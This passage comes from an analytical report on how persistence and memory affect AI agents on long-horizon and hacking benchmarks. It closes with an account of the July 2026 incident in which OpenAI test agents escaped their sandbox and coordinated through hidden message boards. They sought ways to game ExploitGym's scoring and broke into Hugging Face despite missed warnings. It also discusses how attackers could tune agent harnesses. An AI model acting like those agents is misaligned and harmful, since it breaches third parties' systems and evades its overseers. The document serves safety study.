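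The comparison is less damning than it looks, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation that METR never measured. Failures unrelated to task length can also sharply reduce an 80% horizon. If a quarter of the requests inside a company are impossible because the agent lacks a permission or the request makes no sense, the agent can't succeed 80% of the time at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his own argument. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, and METR too has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

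More persistence may not close the gap. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one could work for another month and still not know which of its drafts to keep.

### Simulated months

A purer test of endurance would make every step easy and the run very long. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, and it can keep notes outside its context window. Each task is easy, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens.

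The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents forgot orders or believed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then went off on long tangents and rarely returned to the task. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It had lost its goal of selling drinks but kept sending messages about other things.

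These breakdowns showed no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so running out of room for the history probably wasn't the main cause. Because the individual steps were within the models' ability, the breakdowns are fairly good evidence of weak endurance and weak recovery. They are weaker evidence about memory, because an agent that forgets an order may have failed to write it down or failed to check its notes.

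The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the initial $500 into about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A benchmark like this isolates endurance only while agents struggle to get through the year. Once they do so reliably, their scores depend mostly on business skill, such as how well they bargain and set prices.

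The survival simulation *ASIWorld* shows resumption more clearly because it records rejected commands as well as the outcome. The final score alone would not have shown the retries. Similarly, Kang and colleagues could detect early stopping only because they checked how much of its allowance each run had left.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They use the term "the horizon gap" for the difference between what a model can do in one step and what a whole system can reliably finish.

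METR allows for this by tuning the setup before the main test. It tries a new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures that seem to come from the setup. The resulting time horizon therefore describes the model and harness together. This is sensible for estimating what a competent attacker could do, since the attacker would choose a suitable harness too. It is less helpful for judging whether the model itself has become more persistent. If an improved model is tested with a harness that summarises its history better, the time horizon combines the effects of both improvements.

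One remedy would be to test old and new models in the same set of harnesses. A single standard harness could be unfair, because it may suit one model's behavior and not another's. If the new model lasts longer in every harness, including a crude one that doesn't help it recover, the improvement is probably in the model.

Pass-or-fail scoring makes the problem worse as tasks get longer, because a failure after a week of work has hundreds of possible explanations, while a failure on a one-minute task has few. Chen and colleagues report that researchers are therefore moving towards examining the record of a run step by step. They also warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress as the signals used to test them. For example, a developer might reward an agent for writing regular progress reports, and an evaluator might count those reports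 as evidence that the agent is still on course. The agent would then score well even if the reports described no progress.

### What no benchmark of this kind tests

In METR's tasks, nobody is trying to stop the agent. The tasks are self-contained, the goal is clear, and a failed attempt usually costs only time. A network's defenders can block a route that worked yesterday or end the campaign altogether. In METR's tasks, the detection chance is in effect zero. Vending-Bench 2 comes a little closer, because some of its suppliers overcharge or try to cheat the agent, but they aren't hunting for it. (Simulated cyber attacks add a target to break into, though not always a defender who fights back.)

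The benchmarks also provide little evidence about very high reliability, which matters when one noticed mistake can end a campaign. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons. Measuring them well would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, and if even 2% of those tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Long-horizon benchmarks also don't test agents over real months. A simulated year can pass in a small fraction of a real one, and a task that takes a person a week may take an agent much less. During a real three-month campaign, passwords expire, staff leave, software gets updated, and notes from the first week become misleading. An agent would have to remember its old information and notice when it was wrong. Testing this would take three months, and if time horizons kept doubling at the current rate, those of the newest models would be nearly twice as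 long by the time the results came in.

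## What happens when the same model is made to keep going?

Kang and colleagues varied persistence while holding skill fixed by running the same models with and without permission to quit. They used ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that records partial progress as well as complete success.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 publicly known and already repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An agent receives the flawed version and the repair, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It can reach 16 milestones in five tiers, from triggering the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each milestone, and the agent keeps credit for every milestone it reaches during the run. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns, where a turn is one response from the model and usually one use of a tool.

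Kang and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000 turns and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one condition, a stop response ended the run, as in the original benchmark. In the other, the harness sent the agent a standard request to continue after every stop response, and compacted the history when the context window was nearly full.

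### Agents that quit too early

Under the original rule, 119 of DeepSeek's 123 runs and 114 of MiMo's 123 ended in a stop response. Making the agents continue raised DeepSeek's average from 3.07 milestones to 4.90 (a 60% gain) and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39 (78%). But only about half of the continued runs (53 of 116 for DeepSeek and 22 of 41 for MiMo) reached anything new after the first stop response.

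These results cast doubt on the original benchmark's conclusion that stalled models lacked the reasoning for the next tier. Lee and Brumley saw most models stall in the lower tiers with turns to spare, and argued that if turns had been the problem, the stalled runs would have clustered at the 300-turn limit. But a run also ended whenever the model quit, so the stalled models may have had turns left only because they quit. Lee and Brumley also say that each further capability took roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their own figures for the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, rise much more slowly: about 40 turns for the early tiers, 60 for the next stage and 110 to 200 for complete success.

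Lee and Brumley also tried reminding the models during the 300 turns to continue, to submit work and to consolidate near the end. The results were mixed. GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures that cut runs short became about three times as common. Mythos Preview reached the middle tier slightly more often but fully succeeded on 16 flaws instead of 18. A reminder to keep going can evidently disrupt a model that was already making progress.

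Agents also quit early in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that later played a part in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. It gave agents up to two hours on each of 898 tasks built from real software flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and its run records show that it often judged a flaw unexploitable and quit. The newer model seems to have done worse because it was less persistent, although a gap of eight tasks is small and the two models differ in other ways. Quitting may also have been correct in many cases, since not every task has a known solution and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

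### Did a weaker model overtake GPT-5.5?

Kang and colleagues' most striking results are on the 21 ExploitBench tasks on which Mythos Preview had fully succeeded. They scored each model by coverage, which is the share of the 16 milestones it reached in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks. "Better summaries" in the table refers to a method that restarts the agent from a fresh summary when it begins to stop repeatedly, and that labels any verdict of "impossible" in the summary as unproven.

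| Model | Turn limit | Treatment of stop responses | Coverage, 21 easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2,000 | Run ends | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek | 2,000 | Agent must continue | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2,000 | Agent must continue, better summaries | 51.8% |
| MiMo | 2,000 | Run ends | 32.4% |
| MiMo | 2,000 | Agent must continue | 53.3% |
| MiMo | 2,000 | Agent must continue, better summaries | 67.0% |
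| GPT-5.5 | 300 | Coached to continue | 58.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 300 | Coached to continue | 91.1% |

With better summaries, MiMo fully succeeded on 24% of the tasks and DeepSeek on about 10%. Neither model fully succeeded on any task when it was allowed to quit.

MiMo's 67.0% is higher than GPT-5.5's 58.6%, but MiMo had almost seven times as many turns and a better way of managing its history. GPT-5.5 might have gained just as much from 2,000 turns, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison therefore shows only that a model working for longer can match another model's short-run score, not that persistence made MiMo the more capable attacker. That is still worrying if the longer run is affordable.

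MiMo was probably cheaper to run than GPT-5.5. A MiMo run with better summaries cost $14.56 on average, while Lee and Brumley paid about $67 for each coached GPT-5.5 run across the full set of tasks. The turn limits favored MiMo, but a comparison at equal cost might too.

Mythos Preview's 91.1% is also hard to interpret, because Kang and colleagues chose the 21 tasks on the basis that Mythos Preview had solved them. On the full set of 41, which avoids that problem, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 milestones without coaching, according to the technology news site The Decoder. DeepSeek's three runs with better summaries together covered 44.5%, or about 7 of 16. The unequal limits strengthen the conclusion here, because the weaker model finished well behind despite having far more turns.

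### Why later turns achieve less

DeepSeek made most of its progress early. When it had to continue, it gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Stop responses rose from 1% to 42% of turns between those two periods, but they account for less than half of the decline. If the other turns had stayed as productive, the gain would have fallen only to about 0.9 milestones.

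Continuation also helped less on harder tasks. It added 2.44 milestones for DeepSeek on the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had solved, and 1.20 on the other 20. This is consistent with harder tasks having more steps that the model can't complete however long it keeps going.

Some of the stagnation came from the agents' own notes. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, the agent wrote in a summary that at least one milestone was impossible. After restarting from such a summary, DeepSeek lasted an average of 66 turns before its next stop response, compared with 116 turns otherwise. DeepSeek went on to reach a milestone 10.6% of the time when it had declared that milestone impossible, compared with 21.8% when it hadn't. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%.

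That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. A verdict counted only if the run hadn't yet reached the milestone, whereas runs without a verdict got credit for reaching it at any time, even before they had written a summary. Runs that went well from the start therefore ended up in the second group. Still, the verdicts were wrong at least 61 times, since the agents later reached milestones they had declared impossible. In one DeepSeek run, the agent declared its remaining milestones unattainable, restarted at turn 1,472 from a summary that marked that verdict as unproven, and then succeeded completely.

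Kang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately on DeepSeek. Plain continuation produced 5.95 milestones on the 21 tasks. Restarting when stop responses became frequent raised this to 6.14, and adding the "unproven" label raised it further to 6.65. But the label without the extra restarts produced only 5.32, less than plain continuation. If false verdicts were the agents' main obstacle, the label should have helped by itself. With 21 tasks and three runs of each, though, these small differences may be partly due to chance. The full method's advantage also disappeared when the harness compacted the history at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, perhaps because the agents lost details they needed. Other memory designs did worse than plain continuation on the same tasks.

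### Bigger budgets in simulated network attacks

AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, covers much more of an intrusion than breaking one program. The agent starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the network has no active defenders and that an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Since the attacker has no chance of being detected, persistence costs it only money.

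Each extra token adds less to an agent's success rate as the token budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on a separate set of narrow hacking tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points each time the tokens double. To gain another 25 points at the same rate, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens.

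Persistence stops being good value at some point on such a curve, though there is no sharp point at which it stops working. Irregular, AISI's partner in this work, measures cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With tiny budgets the figure is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes on prolonging runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible targets would do best to quit near where this figure is lowest, but one who wants a particular target may reasonably keep paying.

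A model can sometimes make up for a disadvantage on a single task by working longer. AISI's narrow tasks include six that would take an expert eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

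When a model stalls, it is harder to tell what it lacks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then got stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the results can't show whether such a model lacks the hacking ability for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. One could find out by starting a new agent at step 11 with an accurate, uncluttered account of the first ten steps. If the new agent got through, the first one probably failed because it couldn't sustain the plan.

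### When does extra effort pay?

The benefit of a larger token budget varies at least as much in other fields as it does in hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared AISI's hacking results with five benchmarks from other fields, giving models much larger budgets than usual and many chances to submit an answer. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, improved by less than half a point despite an enormous increase in budget. SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, also improved by less than half a point, but evaluators already give models up to about 16 million tokens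 on it.

Feedback helps explain the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Hackers usually get some feedback too, but ExploitBench provides an unusual amount, since an agent can ask the grader at any time which milestones it has reached. Feedback from a real target is less precise, so attackers may gain less from persistence than the agents did in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

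McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that used the same total number of tokens. The short attempts did better on average, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where success rose from 42% to 61%. The advantage shrank with newer models, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, though the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

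Many models were still improving on the hacking benchmarks when the tests ended, including all ten on the narrow tasks at 50 million tokens and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. However, McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar, counting a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. Of the two models that levelled off on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while a newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

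### A bigger budget or a newer model?

On The Last Ones, newer models brought larger gains than bigger budgets did. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview, announced in April, completed 22. By the time NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that averaged 17 steps, the best US models averaged 28.5. That is 78% more than Opus 4.6 completed with the same token limit. AISI had found that a tenfold increase in budget brought a gain of at most 59%.

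The latest models show an even wider gap between generations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing The Last Ones, The Decoder reports, so AISI has built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models in the title succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

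Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar increase on multi-stage attack scenarios, from an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular doesn't state the budgets, so longer runs could account for part of the increase.

These gains may not all come from skill, since newer models may also be more persistent at the same budget. Kang and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, but it covers only two models and one kind of target.

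Skill also determines how long persistence remains useful. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes, at about 15 successes, and gained almost nothing in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. A half-hour test would have underestimated Mythos Preview far more than Opus 4.6.

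Making a model continue, without changing its skill, increased the number of milestones it reached on ExploitBench by 60% to 80%. Combined with better summaries, continuation doubled MiMo's coverage of the easier tasks. For DeepSeek, plain continuation had almost stopped helping by turn 600. Persistence seems to help most when a task is slightly beyond what a model manages before it quits, and very little when the task is far beyond that.

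This matters for attackers who hope to make up for a weak model by running it longer. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, while the estimated price with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a larger relative of the model that Kang and colleagues tested, was $1.19. For the same money, an attacker could give V4-Pro about 70 times as many tokens. But V4-Pro made less progress than Sonnet 4.5, which had levelled off before 100 million tokens, so most of the extra tokens would probably be wasted.

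## Does remembering failed attempts make an agent more effective?

Extra turns achieve little if an agent spends them repeating what has already failed. Suppose there are ten possible routes into a system, only one works, and an agent has ten attempts. If it never repeats a route, it is certain to find the one that works. If it forgets each attempt and picks a route at random, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so its chance of getting in within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

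Without a defender watching, an agent that forgets its failed attempts can catch up by making more of them, and 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of success. But if a defender notices one failure in 20 and ends the campaign, that agent succeeds at most 69% of the time, however long it continues. The agent that remembers succeeds 80% of the time within its ten attempts, because it makes fewer failed attempts.

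All of this assumes that the agent's memory is accurate.

### Where an agent can keep a lesson

The simplest place to keep failed attempts is the context window, which holds them in full but is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it. Keeping failed attempts there can also cause self-conditioning, possibly even in reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context make similar errors more likely in such models, even when the text marks them as wrong.

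A summary can outlast the session, but it leaves out most of the detail, so an agent that reads it later may be unable to check whether the summary's conclusions were justified.

Files and notes stay on disk after the run ends, and other agents can read them, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion. In *ARIS* (2026), a system for automated research, agents keep a wiki of papers, ideas, experiments and claims, and failed ideas go on a "banlist" for later rounds. A good idea could be banned after one bad test, or stay banned after circumstances change.

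A searchable memory store holds many past attempts, and the harness retrieves those that most resemble the current task. The store can last indefinitely and serve many agents, but a task that looks similar may need a different approach. *REM* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between agents with and without such a store on 99 coding tasks.

Finally, retraining puts the lesson into the model's weights, where it remains after every restart and takes up no context, but a wrong lesson is then hard to find and remove. Retraining is also slower. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), building a memory store for competition mathematics took 10.5 hours, compared with 19.5 hours for retraining by reinforcement learning.

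### Retrying with and without memory

Reflexion (2023) introduced the idea that an agent should write down what went wrong and read it before the next attempt. An agent that tries again may succeed by luck, so a fair test of this idea needs a second agent that gets just as many attempts but remembers none of them.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for AI models controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of the 40 tasks contained a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. The models had up to three attempts at each of three versions of a task. After a failure, the scene usually reset, and either the same agent continued with its full history or a fresh agent started with none. The agents that kept their history did consistently better.

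How often the models recovered from failure depended heavily on their skill. A record of failed attempts is more useful to an agent that can work out why they failed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 60 of 120 cases, then solved 44 of the other 60 with its history available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 111 first attempts and later solved only 20 of those cases, while using more than five times as many tokens. Some of these recoveries would have happened without memory. Telling the strongest models the hidden cause removed most of their errors, whereas weaker models also had trouble carrying out the task.

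This was a favorable test for memory, because the traps guarantee that repeating the first approach won't work. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models up to six attempts at each of a set of more ordinary tasks, on small web pages and in a simulated online shop. Agents that wrote Reflexion-style notes beat agents that simply retried in four of the six combinations of model and environment, and did worse in the other two. In the shop, the notes raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% and reduced the average number of attempts it needed. They lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's success rate from 50% to 46%, although a difference of four goals in 100 could be due to chance.

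Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent saw its own notes. On 134 simulated household chores, agents that always saw their notes solved 76% within six attempts, and agents that never saw them solved 75%. Agents that saw them about three-quarters of the time solved the most, at 81%. The notes affected which chores agents solved more than how many. Agents that always saw them solved 15 chores that agents without them missed, but missed 13 that those agents solved.

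Memory can also save time without improving the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five models a series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. Some agents kept their session and files from one problem to the next, while others started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five models still scored higher with memory.

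The early lead came mostly from reaching a first working solution sooner (about nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3) and sometimes from a better first solution. After that, memory gave no general advantage, and some agents applied an old lesson too broadly. A head start of a few minutes matters little to an attacker who has months. However, the experiment may understate the value of remembering specific failures, because it used related problems rather than repeated attempts at the same one.

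### When forgetting helps

In long searches for a better solution, clearing the agent's history often works better than keeping it. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested this on four tasks, including writing a program for a coding contest and speeding up code for a simulated chip. Their method throws away the agent's conversation and every solution except the best one, then starts a new agent from that solution.

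The cleanest comparison began with contest runs that had stopped improving. Each agent proposed 30 more solutions, either with its history or without it.

| Set-up | Gain when continuing | Cost | Gain after forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four agents that see each other's solutions | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

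Forgetting had the higher average in every set-up. It also cost little more than half as much, because the model no longer had to process a long history at every turn. The comparison covers one task with three repeats, and the gains varied a lot between repeats, especially for the team of four.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that a milder kind of forgetting helped, which clears the conversation but keeps all the agent's files. Across 11 tasks, it raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running several continuations and keeping the best, without clearing anything, raised the score to 0.57. Combining the two methods raised it to 0.71.

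Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, built a research system in which no agent keeps its conversation from one call to the next. The harness stores the solutions and their measured results, and shows each new agent only what it needs. On the chip task, the system matched the best rival's final result with 68 million tokens instead of 986 million. Discarding conversations may not explain most of this saving, because the system also assigns each agent a specific experiment, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version whose agents kept their conversations. They did test a version whose agents could read the full record of everyone's attempts. In a single full-length run, its final code was about 20% slower than the normal system's average.

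These systems all keep the best solution so far, which contains much of what earlier agents learned. An attacker who hasn't yet broken in may have nothing comparable to keep. When Kang and colleagues adapted Tan's method to ExploitBench, DeepSeek reached 13% fewer milestones on the easier tasks than it had with ordinary summaries, at about the same cost. Failed attempts to exploit a flaw may reveal details about the target that the working code doesn't contain.

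### How old conclusions narrow the search

Tan and colleagues found that agents changed a median of 40 lines of code at a time in the ten proposals after forgetting, compared with 6 for agents that continued without forgetting. The agents that had forgotten also did about three times as much reasoning per proposal.

On the chip task, agents working alone ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and those turns used two-thirds of the money spent. In all but one of those turns, the agent declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent said it had reached the "practical limit" when its code took 1,710 clock cycles, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team that forgot its failed attempts reached 1,077. The agent had concluded from the failure of its recent ideas that nothing else would work, and that conclusion stayed in its context for the following turns.

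Restarting an agent doesn't help if it resumes the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of a rival system, CORAL, that made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued to a billion. In 98% of the run's final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. CORAL had restarted each agent in the conversation where it had decided to stop.

Summarising the history isn't enough either. Cai and colleagues ran eight agents separately on the same task, and the agents' best scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each agent mostly refined the kind of solution it had settled on early, even though the harness regularly compacted its history. Clearing the conversation can help an agent move to a different approach, but doesn't always. In one run on a shape-packing puzzle, one of four fresh agents switched to a very different approach and the other three stayed close to the old one.

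Remembering failed attempts doesn't have to narrow the search for solutions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared AI agents with people who had entered the same programming contest. The agents' performance levelled off during runs of up to three days, while the human contestants kept improving for days and the top ten overtook the agents. People presumably remember their failures too, but seem better at deciding which ones still matter.

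### A record or a verdict?

The ten routes can illustrate the harm a false conclusion does. Suppose three agents sometimes make mistakes, so that even the right route fails 20% of the time. The first forgets every attempt. The second permanently rules out a route after one failure. The third records only that it tried the route and what happened, and goes through the list again once it has tried all ten.

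| What the agent keeps | Success within 10 attempts | Within 20 | Within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 81% | 98% |
| A verdict ("dead end") | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A record ("tried once, failed") | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The agent that records verdicts does as well as any in the first ten attempts. But if it wrongly crosses off the right route, it can never succeed, and by 20 attempts it has fallen behind the agent with no memory at all. (The example assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that makes the same mistake on every pass gains nothing from going through the list again.)

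Zhang and colleagues' harness guards against this error by separating ideas that were tested properly but brought no improvement from ideas whose test crashed or gave wrong output, because a crash is poor evidence that the idea is bad.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that stored records of their actions and results with agents that stored rules and summaries inferred from their experience. The agents practised on simulated chores, shopping and science experiments, then attempted new tasks of the same kinds. On average across three models, agents succeeded 41% of the time without memory, 49% with rules and summaries, and 53.5% with records. Storing both did no better than storing rules and summaries alone.

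The best design, at 59.9%, stored only records. Its agents drew up advice from the records when a task seemed to need it, then discarded the advice. This design also made the fewest calls to the model. When agents saved the same kind of advice for reuse, success fell in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that a bad rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent may infer it again from records of behavior the rule influenced. Their evidence for this cycle is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that records are completely free of the influence of old mistakes.

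An accurate record of what the agent tried and what happened is therefore the kind of memory that matters most for risk. It lets an attacker avoid pointless repetition, which saves money and gives defenders fewer failures to notice, without ruling out any approach. A recorded conclusion about what is possible saves effort if it is correct, but a wrong one can make an agent act as if it had quit, even with months of budget left.

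Drawing wrong conclusions from failed attempts probably makes some of today's agents less dangerous than they could be. Defenders shouldn't rely on this, because an attacker can set up the harness to keep the log of attempts and clear the conversation.

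## What did a model trained for persistence do in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. METR calls this model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, and they faced the same test on the same network. The incident is therefore a kind of natural experiment on persistence, although the models also differed in many other ways.

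### From a missing file to a break-in

The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent worked on the problem for a long time and tried to get online through Artifactory, a service in OpenAI's network that agents could use to install software, but failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, partly with the help of these notes, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

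In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. On June 27, OpenAI received an alert that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. The agents then generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down on July 4.

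This time OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt Artifactory. The rebuild also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were online again just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), and by that evening they had a new message board that worked by a different method.

Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9 to July 13. Its reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. They were unevenly spread, with 1,135 on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

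On July 9 the agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset. Early the next morning, the same agent tricked Hugging Face's servers into revealing secrets, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They copied private data and source code before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

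Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, another alert about Artifactory led OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, the same ones Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

The agents were looking for a way to cheat. In an ExploitGym task, an agent is supposed to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. METR found that within hours of setting up the main July board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test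 made no such check, so any of these agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag it already had.

On ExploitBench, wrong conclusions had made agents give up too early. Here, a wrong conclusion kept hundreds of them working for days.

### Why the warnings didn't stop it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, at least three of them before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting online when they weren't supposed to. The June 27 alert led responders to the board again. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who dealt with the July outage. They treated the outage as a security hole in one service, closed the hole and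 restarted the tests.

The decision on June 27 is harder to understand because the responders knew roughly what the agents were doing. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so an alert traced to one may seem to need no further explanation.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its agents' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting), but mainly on internal coding work and not on research runs like these. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

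Hugging Face had fainter signals. In May, OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed credentials to set up a relay on its platform, though OpenAI has found no connection between that and the July attack. During the attack, Hugging Face's automatic checks turned some agents away as bots and blocked at least one upload that contained a secret. Such events are common on large websites. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts its security data flagged the attack by connecting several signals.

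Hugging Face cut off the agents about 58 hours after they first obtained secrets from its servers. That delay was shorter than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, but the agents took only half a day to spread from one server to several clusters.

OpenAI noticed the agents on June 27 and let them continue. It removed them after the outage, then unintentionally let them start again. The two detections took one message board from the agents and kept them offline for about three days. In the simple model of retries, by contrast, an attacker's campaign ends when the defender notices a failure.

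### How much of the attack was due to HPIM's training?

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 700 of the 1,200 or so agents on the main message board had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran HPIM and 5% ran Sol. (These figures depend heavily on analysis by other agents running Sol, which made errors that the investigators didn't always catch quickly.)

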